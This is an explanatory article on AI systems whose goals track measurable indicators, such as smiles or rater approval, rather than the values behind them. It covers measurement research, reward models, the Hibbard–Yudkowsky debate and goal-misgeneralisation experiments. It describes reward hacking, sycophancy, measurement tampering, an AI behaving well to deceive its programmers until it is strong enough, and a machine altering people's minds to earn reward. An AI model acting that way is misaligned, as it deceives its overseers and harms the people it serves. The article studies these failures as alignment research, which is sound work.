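# When an AI's goal tracks the measurable signs of a value instead of the value

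## What is the difference between a value and its indicators?

Much of what people care about is hard to observe directly, so they rely on signs that are easier to see, such as a smile for happiness, a blood test for health, or a high rating for good advice. Developers who train an AI on these signs may end up with a system that pursues the signs themselves. It would try to produce smiles whether or not anyone was happy, and it might well still describe its goal as "happiness". This is one of the failures studied in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue.

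The *underlying value* is what people want for its own sake in a given case. An *indicator* is an observable sign that they use to judge whether the value is present. Smiles and people's reports of how satisfied they feel are indicators of happiness. Biomarkers, which are measurable features of the body such as blood pressure or blood sugar, are indicators of health. The usual indicator of an AI assistant's helpfulness is the approval of raters, people whom the developer asks to judge its answers. Whether something is an indicator or the value depends on what people want in that case. For example, a portrait photographer may want the smile itself, which makes the smile the value.

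An AI that pursues a goal needs an internal category for the outcomes that achieve it, called its *goal concept*. The category's boundary determines which outcomes count, and the word that the AI or its developers attach to the category has very little effect. If the boundary follows the underlying value wherever the value and its indicator differ, the AI has a *value concept*. If it follows the indicator in those cases, the AI has an *indicator concept*.

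Situations in which the two differ are *conflict cases*. A waiter smiling through a miserable shift is one, and so is a woman reading contentedly with a blank face. Everywhere else the two concepts sort outcomes identically, so an observer who never sees a conflict case can't tell from the AI's choices which concept it has. (A real system might also have something messier, which follows the value in some conflict cases and the indicator in others, or it might have no unified goal at all.)

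### From the value to the reward

Several steps separate a value from the number that trains an AI. The value helps cause the indicator, a sensor detects the indicator, a person or system stores the sensor's output as a record, and a program computes a reward from the record.

| Step | Happiness | Health | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The person is happy | The patient is well and stays well | The answer solves the user's problem |
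| Indicator | A smile | Blood sugar | A rater's approval |
| Sensor | Camera and face-reading software | Laboratory analyser | Rating form |
| Record | A log entry, "smile" | A number in the patient's file | A row in a table of ratings |
| Reward | Points per logged smile | Points for a number in the normal range | A score from a model fitted to the ratings |

Every effect in this chain has other possible causes. People also smile to be polite or because a photographer asks them to. Skipping breakfast lowers a blood sugar reading without making anyone healthier. A sensor can register a shadow across the face as a muscle movement. Survey scores also depend on how they are collected. *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates* (Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui, 2025) found that telephone interviewers tend to collect higher well-being scores than online forms do. A typing error, or anyone with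 permission to edit the file, can alter the record, and a bug can alter the reward.

An AI's goal concept could correspond to any of these steps. The later the step, the more ways the AI can satisfy the goal while the value is absent. An AI whose goal is smiles has to get them from people somehow, whereas an AI whose goal is log entries reading "smile" can get them from people, from pictures of people, or by editing the log. Measurement tampering means interfering with measurements so that they indicate a good outcome that did not occur.

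### How well faces show emotion

Smiling is only loosely linked to happiness. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on six emotions, including happiness, and the facial expression popularly associated with each. People smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But one meta-analysis cited in the review, covering 47 studies and 3,599 participants, found the expected face in only 19% of emotional episodes, averaged across the emotions. The correlation between the intensity of the face and the measure of emotion was .32.

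Many researchers have treated the "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes, as the mark of authentic happiness. People can produce it on purpose when they are not happy. It is also often missing when one would expect it. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. In one, 8 of 55 winners made a Duchenne smile, all during a social interaction. In the other, 25 of 119 did. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

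These figures mostly concern what Barrett and colleagues call reliability, which is how often people show the expression when they feel the emotion. Anyone who wants to infer happiness from a smile also needs to know how often people smile when they are not happy, and most published studies don't report that. Suppose people are happy half the time and smile in 20% of their happy moments. If they also smile in 10% of their other moments, a smile makes happiness two-thirds likely, because happy smiles outnumber the rest two to one. If they smile in 20% of their other moments, a smile is no evidence of happiness.

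Later papers disagree about how to describe the link between emotions and facial expressions. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average co-occurrence of .13 when they counted only complete expressions and .23 when they included partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and that of the expression was .30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that the same data show a substantial association, as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology.

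Both sides can be right by their own standards. A correlation of .30 is respectable for a psychological finding, but it means that differences in one variable account for only about 9% of the differences in the other (.30 squared). That is a weak basis for judging how a particular person feels, and a weaker one for rewarding a machine. Later steps in the chain weaken the correlation further. In a simple linear chain the correlations multiply, so if software tracked the face with a correlation of .8 (again an invented figure), the correlation between the emotion and the record would be about .24.

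Facial expressions probably indicate happiness better than they indicate most emotions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, researchers coded photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. Happiness was one of only three emotions out of 13 that the actors portrayed with moderate reliability and specificity. But those faces were posed, and "happiness" covers many different feelings. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) filmed 163 Dutch speakers, each alone in a room, recounting times when they had felt 22 different positive emotions. Smiling was a distinctive sign of eight, including amusement and elation, but not of the other 14, which included gratitude, hope and awe. People may still have smiled when they felt grateful, but smiling did not distinguish gratitude from the other pleasant emotions.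 A comparison with unpleasant emotions would probably have shown larger differences, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, a system that counted smiles would be better at finding amusement than gratitude.

### What people report about their own lives

Most of these studies compare people's facial expressions with what they say they feel, so they test one indicator against another. Self-reports have their own distortions. One of the best documented appeared in a very large survey in early 2009, when the polling company Gallup asked Americans to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. A randomly chosen half of the respondents answered questions about politics first, and they placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower. That difference is nearly as large as the 0.8 gap between unemployed people and full-time workers in the same survey. Because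 the groups were chosen at random, it can't have come from the lives they had been leading.

In *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, Deaton and Stone (2016) found that asking people about the direction of the country lowered their ratings of their own lives only if they disapproved of that direction. They describe such effects as large and hard to remove. But Gallup reported that putting a neutral question about personal life between the two questions removed most of the effect. The OECD (2025) now advises national statistics offices to put well-being questions near the start of a survey and never directly after questions on subjects such as income or political beliefs.

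Whether the political questions distorted only the measurement or also affected well-being depends on what well-being is, and philosophers disagree about that. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasant experience outweighs unpleasant experience. A person's answer on the ladder is then evidence about those experiences, and it may be wrong. Objective-list theories hold that certain things improve a life whatever the person thinks of them. Griffin (1998), in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’*, gives happiness, knowledge, accomplishment and personal relations as examples. On these theories the answer is rather indirect evidence, since a contented person may lack knowledge or friends.

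A life-satisfaction theory, by contrast, holds that a life goes well when the person living it judges that it does, so a sincere judgement is at least part of what well-being consists in. Some versions add conditions, such as that the judgement be informed. Suppose a man sincerely judges his life a success while feeling wretched most days. A hedonist will call this a conflict case, because the indicator is present and the value is absent, but a life-satisfaction theorist does not have to. On both views, the number he gives an interviewer is still an indicator, because he may round it up out of politeness.

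On the life-satisfaction theory, then, the political questions may have made people's lives go worse for a few minutes, provided they changed how people judged their lives and not just how they answered. Many people will find that hard to accept. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (Plant, 2026) argues that the theory is implausible and that it is a kind of desire theory, on which well-being consists in getting what one wants. One objection, set out in a 2023 version of the paper as "whimsicality", is that the theory lets people settle how well their lives are going for any reason and at any time. Plant still regards satisfaction surveys as useful. The dispute matters in practice for AI because listing the cases where happiness and its signs conflict, or judging that a system has confused the two, requires some view of what happiness is.

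### How rewards train an AI

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After the agent acts, a program returns a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to more reward more probable, and over many rounds the policy moves towards whatever earns the highest expected total reward. This adjustment is made from outside the network, and nothing in the algorithm requires the trained network to represent reward or have it as a goal.

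For many tasks, nobody can write a program that scores the underlying value, such as the helpfulness of a piece of advice. Developers instead use a *proxy reward*, which is computed from an indicator. For language models, this often comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict how a person would rate an output. Typically, a rater sees two answers, A and B, to the same request and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The scores therefore summarise raters' preferences, and reflect helpfulness only as far as those preferences do.

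To train a language model on human ratings, developers start with one that can already write fluent answers, collect raters' comparisons of answers, and train a reward model to predict them. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, partly because the reward model's predictions become unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. A model is *reward hacking* when it earns a high proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

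### The signal and the goal

Even when the training signal is an indicator, it doesn't follow that the trained system has a goal about that indicator. Anyone with access to the training code can check what the signal is, and for assistants trained on ratings it is plainly an indicator. A claim about the system's goal, however, is a claim about the inside of a network.

Suppose a shop robot earns reward whenever a camera detects a customer smiling, and that in training all the pleased customers smiled and no others did. The robot might learn a policy that aims to please customers, one that aims to make them smile, or one that has little or no goal and consists of habits, such as holding the door and finding the right shelf quickly. All three could earn the same reward, so which one it learns has to depend on something else, such as which policy is easiest for the network to learn.

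The inference is no safer in the other direction. If an infallible judge of customers' feelings replaced the camera and the customers stayed the same, a policy that aims at smiles would still score perfectly, because training would still contain no conflict cases. It is safer to infer that a policy aims at the indicator when the training set contains conflict cases that the reward resolves in favour of the indicator. If some customers smiled from embarrassment and the robot was still rewarded, training favoured policies that also seek embarrassed smiles.

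### Getting "smile" wrong and getting it right

If the robot ends up pursuing the wrong thing, it may have learned the wrong concept of "smile", one that includes grimaces, printed faces or trick lighting. Or it may have learned the concept correctly, when its developers wanted happiness. These errors have different causes and remedies, though people often discuss them as one.

Misdrawn boundaries are a familiar engineering problem. When Manokara and colleagues compared commercial face-reading software with a trained human coder, they had to discard 15 of the 25 facial movements the software scores because agreement was too poor, though some of the disagreement may have been the fault of the coder, since there was only one. The lip movement in a smile was among the ten they kept. Better cameras and more labelled faces should help with the other 15, but they would not help a robot that recognises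 every smile correctly and treats the embarrassed customer's smile as success. That robot needs information about cases where the indicator and the value conflict, which a larger collection of correctly labelled smiles does not contain.

A machine rewarded for observed human happiness, as the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001, could misidentify the signs of happiness, or identify them correctly when they don't reflect real happiness. A medical system could fail in the same two ways. A laboratory may misread a blood sample, or it may read the sample correctly while a drug improves the biomarker without helping the patient, as several drugs have done. In language models, the first kind of error occurs when a reward model mispredicts the raters' judgments, and developers can reduce it by collecting more ratings. But if the raters like being agreed with, a reward model that predicts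 them more accurately will also more accurately reward sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they like to hear.

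## What did Hibbard propose in 2001, and what was wrong with it?

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that machines far more intelligent than people should get their rewards from signs of human happiness. He defended the idea for years, revised it, and withdrew it in 2012. His main critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which worked on the safety of such machines. In their debate, they often mixed up the two errors described above (drawing the boundary of "smile" in the wrong place, and drawing it correctly when the aim was happiness, not smiles) with a further charge, that the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy.

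### The original column

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) began by rejecting Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people. He argued that any set of laws is ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. He preferred to choose the machine's rewards and let it learn how to behave.

Hibbard proposed that relatively simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. These machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and other measures of quality of life, such as health and wealth, and the predictions would count as rewards too. Hibbard called the resulting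 motive "unconditional love for all humans".

The recogniser would serve the same purpose as a reward model does for today's language models, and both depend heavily on who supplies the judgements and what those people can see. In the column, Hibbard does not say who would supply them, but in a draft law he wrote two years later, he chose "human behavior experts" (Hibbard, 2003). An expert who judges by face, voice and posture will label a miserable waiter with a convincing smile as happy, and the recogniser will learn to do the same.

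Hibbard did warn in his column against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because the machine might then gain from the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people have a happiness of 8 out of 10 and a tenth has a happiness of 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 if the tenth person dies. He wanted the machine to be more like a mother, who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it. But this warning concerns how the machine combines happiness across people, and the column has no similar warning about how it detects happiness in any one of them.

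### Drugs and mannequins

In May 2003, Hibbard used SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, to criticise the Singularity Institute's safety guidelines. The institute hoped to build an AI that could reason about why its values were good. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) argued that designers should start with simple measures of human happiness and leave the rest to learning. He pointed out that a baby first loves its mother for touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As the baby learns about the world, it connects those simple values to a much richer set of values about her. He expected the same to happen in any truly intelligent AI.

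Durant Schoon (2003), another subscriber, asked why it would happen, and why it would happen in the right way. He warned that a machine that followed the letter of its values might fill people with microscopic robots that altered their brain chemistry to keep them blissful. He also doubted that happiness was the right target, because he saw it as a signal that a person has achieved a goal, not as the goal itself.

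Yudkowsky had challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that would make advanced AI safer. Hibbard answered with a draft law that applied to any learning machine above a certain speed (he guessed 10^15 operations per second). The machine's only initial source of reward had to be human happiness, as measured by a trained recogniser.

Yudkowsky objected that "euphoride", an imaginary drug that causes euphoria, would satisfy this rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He said the machine would seem to work until it had the physical means to replace people with mannequins, or until it calculated that it could win the resulting fight. Hibbard quoted the objection in his reply the next day and answered that it described a crude loop of stimulus and response, which has nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he wrote, predicts the long-term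 effects of its actions. It would build a model of the world that equates happiness with a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He gave himself as an example: he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never led him to think he should give her drugs or replace her with "a doll and a tape recording".

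This is a good answer to the idea that the machine would pursue whatever smile was nearest, but it doesn't deal with the drug. A machine built this way would use a model linking happiness to family and work to predict what leads to reward. If the model is accurate, it will also predict that a permanent supply of euphoride leads to reward, perhaps with less effort and more reliably than family life does. Foresight doesn't prevent this, because the drug also brings reward in the long run. In both the 2001 design and the 2003 draft, the recogniser was the source of the reward. The machine's later learning could change its beliefs about how to earn reward, but neither version provided a way for that learning to correct the recogniser.

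Hibbard's example of his wife is also weaker than it looks. He presumably enjoyed the sound of her happiness because he already cared about her, whereas the machine would start by valuing the sound.

Hibbard replied that the same objection applies to any "grounded" definition of values, meaning one tied to something observable. He was probably right, but this does little to defend his own definition. He also argued that ungrounded definitions leave a loophole for powerful institutions, because a company could interpret a vague word like "friendliness" however it liked and no inspector could prove it wrong. An indicator that is a poor goal for a machine can still be useful to a regulator, who needs something to check.

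### Could a superintelligence mistake a smiley for a smile?

Hibbard changed the recogniser in a 2004 symposium paper, which he later quoted from in *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006). He proposed two sets of learning processes that would run at the same time. One would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward would be agreement from the people it currently recognised. The other would learn how to act, and its reward would be human happiness as the first set defined it. He thought this was safer than a fixed recogniser because the world would keep changing, especially once it contained intelligent machines.

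The dispute resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter, published as Yudkowsky (2008), quotes the 2001 column as an example of technical failure, in which a program does something other than what its programmers expected. Yudkowsky asks whether Hibbard's machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

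Hibbard complained that he had since moved on from the fixed recogniser, and that the scenario was absurd in any case. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) publicly accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason" by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

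Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could distinguish a molecular smiley from a happy woman's face. Even an ordinary program could do that by checking whether any pixel differs between the two images. He asked instead whether the machine would *classify* them differently. A librarian can tell a paperback from a hardback and still count both as books. Likewise, a machine could know every physical difference between the smiley and the face and still count both as smiles. The classification depends on what the person asking for it wants, so the machine needs information that isn't in the images.

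He illustrated this with a well-known story about the US Army. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of forest without tanks. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the other 100 photographs perfectly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The held-back photographs had the same coincidence, so testing on them could not expose the mistake.

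The story may well be a legend. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, an essay about his dispute with Hibbard, says that it "might or might not be fact" and that he never found an original source. The computer scientist Ed Fredkin believed he was the source. In an email printed in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, he recalls hearing a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. Afterwards he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day. His version reverses the weather and describes a suggestion from the audience rather than a failed army test.

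The argument holds even if the story is false, as long as some feature nobody noticed could coincide with the label in every example, including the test examples. A cleverer network would not necessarily have done better. Yudkowsky asks Hibbard to imagine researchers who wanted to detect cloudy days, used the same photographs and labels, and were dismayed to get a tank detector. Those researchers would have called their network stupid for detecting tanks instead of clouds.

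*Magical Categories* applies the same reasoning to smiles. The machine trains on three smiles labelled positive and on four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. It later becomes superintelligent and encounters eleven new, unlabelled things. Two ways of classifying everything appear below.

| Things to classify | Label in training | The concept people want | Another concept that fits |
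|---|---|---|---|
| 3 human smiles | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat, a car | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| 1 new human smile | None | Smile | Smile |
| 2 new frowns, 2 new cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | None | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| 2 molecular smiley faces | None | Not a smile | Smile |

Both concepts match all eleven training labels and agree on nine of the eleven new things. They differ only on the molecular smileys. The training data contains no information about these, and more photographs of cats would not add any. Which concept the learning algorithm learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some of the concepts that fit the data over others.

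A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept divides those images into positive and negative ones, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. If the images are only two pixels by two, there are 16 images and 2^16, or 65,536, concepts. Even if a teacher labels 12 of the 16 images, each of the other four could be positive or negative, so 16 concepts still fit the labels.

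This proves that labelled examples alone don't determine the boundary, but it doesn't prove that a machine is likely to get the boundary wrong. The same argument applies to children, yet they learn what a smile is from a limited number of faces, presumably because their inductive biases are similar to those of the people teaching them. Counting concepts can't establish how often a trained network's biases are similar enough, which is an empirical question.

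In his best answer, on 15 June 2006, Hibbard wrote that people constantly depend on agreeing about classifications to understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind rewarded for agreeing with people will therefore learn to classify as they do. He expected some ambiguous cases, but did not think that whether a molecular smiley is a human being was one of them. He also accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize as accurately as any human".

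This largely answers the objection about the boundary, at least for cases on which people agree. Yudkowsky had said that the missing information must come from somewhere, and in the 2004 design it comes from people, who can tell the machine whether a new kind of object counts. Current AI models also support the reply's prediction about recognition, since they can easily explain why a drawing of a smile isn't a happy person.

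Timing is one difficulty that remains. Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that nobody corrects the machine about molecular smileys while it is too weak to make them, because the question never comes up. Once it can make them, a vast number of smileys would outweigh people's "frantic frowns". The correction works only if the machine asks before it acts, which nothing in the passage Hibbard quoted requires.

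There may also be no consensus in the cases that matter most. *Magical Categories* mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman who was on life support with severe brain damage. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off that support would be murder, since nobody then was in her condition. New technology creates cases that people have not yet thought about and may need a long moral argument to decide. Hibbard's machine could wait for the outcome, but it could not learn it in advance because there would be no consensus to learn from.

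The other weakness is that agreement is itself an indicator. Yudkowsky imagined the 2004 machine building tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard could reply, as he did about smileys, that people don't count speakers as people. But in his design, the recogniser learns from the people it already recognises. If it ever accepts something that isn't a person, that thing will help determine what counts as a person from then on.

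### What if the recogniser were perfect?

Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that the machine has learned the concept Hibbard wanted, one that covers every facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and no others. The machine would appear to work at first, while it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had superintelligence and its own advanced manufacturing, it would fix people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of them.

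This objection is stronger than the one about molecular smileys, but the essay spends only a few lines on it. Hibbard's replies about accuracy and consensus don't answer it, because even if everyone agrees that a fixed smile is a smile, and the machine classifies it as one, smiles are still the wrong target.

One reader commented under the essay that an AI which wanted as many smiles as possible would have little interest in the few it could get by pleasing its programmers, because it could make far more later. Once it understood this, it would behave well mainly to deceive the programmers until it was strong enough. Its good behaviour during development would then be very poor evidence about its goal.

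Hibbard proposed to reward more than smiles. His recogniser would also take in voices and body language, and the machine's goal would include people's predicted health and wealth. A person with a surgically fixed grin might sound distressed and would hardly be in good health. Each added indicator rules out some ways of satisfying the others without making people happy. But a person can still be healthy and rich, and seem cheerful in company, while feeling wretched.

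Hibbard tried to close this gap by changing what the recogniser looks for. On 7 June 2006 he set out six conditions he thought any fair test of his idea should include. The machine should recognise human emotions as accurately as people do, and keep relearning how to do so. It should treat anyone who dies as maximally unhappy. If maximal unhappiness is 0, the tenth person's death in the earlier example now lowers the average from 7.4 to 7.2, so the machine no longer gains from it. Hibbard also wanted the machine to gain nothing from simply changing the number of people, to give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and to model what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another. Yudkowsky called the list "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", but the rule about deaths does repair the fault Hibbard had warned about in 2001.

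Another subscriber, Robin Lee Powell, objected that the machine could meet all six conditions by finding the pleasure centres in people's brains and leaving them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that the machine should look for expressions of "long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure". He argued that people recognise this satisfaction in those who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy intelligent conversation, but not in someone whose pleasure centres are permanently stimulated. Powell said that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine would pursue only what makes them happy. Hibbard answered that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, and that "the whole way they live" expresses them too.

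Of all Hibbard's replies, this one comes closest to answering the objection that the indicator isn't the value. It widens the indicator to include almost everything observable about a person, which rules out the fixed grin and the drugged stupor because neither looks like a satisfied life. But some people are not satisfied even though their whole way of life looks satisfied. The reply therefore greatly reduces the number of cases where the indicator and the value conflict, but the machine still has a reason to produce the remaining ones if they are easier to produce than real satisfaction.

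### Making people easier to satisfy

Powell replied that if pleasure centres would not do, the machine could switch on "the 'satisfaction centers', or whatever". Hibbard answered the point about pleasure centres but not this one, although the problem Powell raised is close to the error Hibbard admitted six years later.

Hibbard's 2008 paper *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* made life satisfaction the centre of his proposal. As he later quoted it, the paper would allow a mind to have far more than normal human intelligence only if it valued "the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds". Hibbard (2012) withdrew the idea in a one-page note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He wrote that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying people so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He described this as an instance of a general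 problem with reinforcement learning, and credited earlier accounts of it to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey.

Suppose a young woman will be satisfied with her life only if she becomes a surgeon. The machine could help her through ten years of training, and she might still fail. Or it could slightly change her brain so that she would be just as satisfied keeping a garden. She would then be active, have friends, find her work meaningful and sincerely say that her life is going well. A perfect recogniser would classify her as satisfied, because she really would be.

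None of Hibbard's earlier replies helps here. Greater accuracy makes no difference when there is no mistake to detect. The human consensus in the 2004 design doesn't prevent the problem either, because the machine can change the people whose agreement trains it. His fourth condition, that unhappiness should weigh more than happiness, would make the machine focus on the people who are hardest to please, and those are the people it would gain most by altering.

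This charge also differs from the other two because it does not depend on a gap between happiness and its signs. On a life-satisfaction theory, the altered woman's life may be going very well, unless the theory also requires her judgement to be free of manipulation. A machine with a flawless concept of life satisfaction could therefore alter her in this way. Many people would still object, because they want their lives to go well by their current standards and want to decide for themselves how those standards change. If so, life satisfaction was only part of the underlying value, and Hibbard had left out the rest.

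A minor suggestion in the 2001 column already contained the same incentive. Hibbard thought it dangerous to make machines want human company, since they might force their company on people who preferred to be alone. He suggested rewarding machines when people wanted to be with them, so that they would try to attract people instead. But a machine could earn that reward by doing anything that made people want its company, not only by being pleasant.

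Hibbard accepted some changes to people. The column looks forward to human minds moving into machines with a built-in love for everyone, which would gradually make those minds unlearn their selfish emotions. People would know the terms and choose whether to accept them in return for greater intelligence and an indefinite lifespan. The machine in the 2012 note, however, would not need anyone's consent to modify people, and would choose the modifications because they are convenient.

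Hibbard still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, and called it "moot" now that he had admitted the true error. He had also replaced the proposal in a later paper, which defined an AI's goals over its learned model of the world. "Moot" is a fair verdict on the 2001 design, since one fatal flaw is reason enough not to build something. It is less apt for anyone designing a replacement, because the flaws need different repairs. If a machine counts molecular smileys as smiles, a rule against altering people would not stop it from making them out of spare hydrogen. A machine that classifies every smile correctly could still decide that the easiest way to satisfy the young woman is to remove her desire to be a surgeon.

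## Why would training produce a goal about the indicator?

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about a machine that nobody could build, but researchers can now test part of the question by training simpler systems and seeing what they pursue. Two separate reasons to expect a goal about the indicator are *ambiguity* and *label error*. In the case of ambiguity, the indicator and the value agree in every training case, so both concepts fit the data equally well and the system may learn either. In the case of label error, they sometimes disagree and the label comes from the indicator, so the indicator concept fits the data better.

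Researchers usually call it *goal misgeneralisation* when the reward was right throughout training but the system learned a different goal that also earned it, and *goal misspecification* when the reward itself was wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both problems. The distinction is still useful because better labels reduce errors in the reward but don't determine which goal the system learns when several would earn the same reward.

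### When the indicator and the value always agree

Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers from an AI assistant, approving every helpful one and rejecting every unhelpful one. A concept of helpfulness and a concept of approval both predict all 1,000 labels. As with Yudkowsky's molecular smileys, which one the network learns then depends on its inductive bias, and also on luck, such as its random starting weights. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point about a model that learns to answer questions from a person who is always right. The model could learn to give the correct answer or the answer the person would give, and both policies are optimal in training.

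None of this implies that training will produce a goal about the indicator rather than the value. That outcome may be more likely if the indicator is a simpler concept or provides more frequent feedback. A rater's approval arrives within minutes, for example, while it may take months to find out whether the advice worked.

The best-known experiment on ambiguity uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin earned points, 10 in all, so the reward was exactly right. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored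 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so raw scores need to be compared with a baseline. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, and their agent scored almost the same as with a visible one.

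Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. These levels are conflict cases where the reward matched the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to find more of them. The method favours training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and an agent that follows the wrong goal will fall short mainly in conflict cases. This works only if the reward in those cases is correct.

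The CoinRun agents' goal is harder to identify. Each of Langosco and colleagues' agents had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward was coming. In levels with an end wall that agents could pass through, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, the actor went through it and kept moving right. So the critic had learned something like "reach the wall", while the actor had learned something like "move right". Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour alone, so a system can meet their definition without representing a goal or wanting anything.

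One of Shah and colleagues' own cases comes closer to an agent that relies on an indicator. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an initially unknown order. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could have detected the mistake, because its inputs included its past rewards, which kept getting worse.

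Which feature an agent will favour is hard to predict. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, going by colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as red crosses and black diamonds, and tested them in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects. The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Nothing in training had required this consistency, so ambiguous training can give an agent stable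 preferences that nobody chose.

### When the labels follow the indicator

Now suppose that approval and real helpfulness agree on only 960 of the 1,000 answers. The other 40 flatter users' mistaken opinions, and the raters approved of them. A concept of approval still predicts all 1,000 labels, while a concept of helpfulness predicts only 960, and training corrects the 40 misses as errors.

A learner might still prefer helpfulness if that concept were much simpler. For an idealised learner that follows Bayes' rule, the helpfulness concept has to treat 4% of the labels as noise, which takes an extra 1,000 × H(0.04) bits, or about 242, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Each extra bit halves the odds of helpfulness, so the learner will prefer it only if its inductive bias favoured helpfulness by more than 2^242 to 1 from the start. Equivalently, the learner can still prefer the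 approval concept if that concept takes up to 242 more bits to describe. At eight bits per character, that is about 30 characters, roughly the length of "raters like being agreed with".

| Conflict cases in 1,000 labels | Labels that approval predicts | Labels that helpfulness predicts | Advantage of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 960 | 242 bits |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996 | 38 bits |
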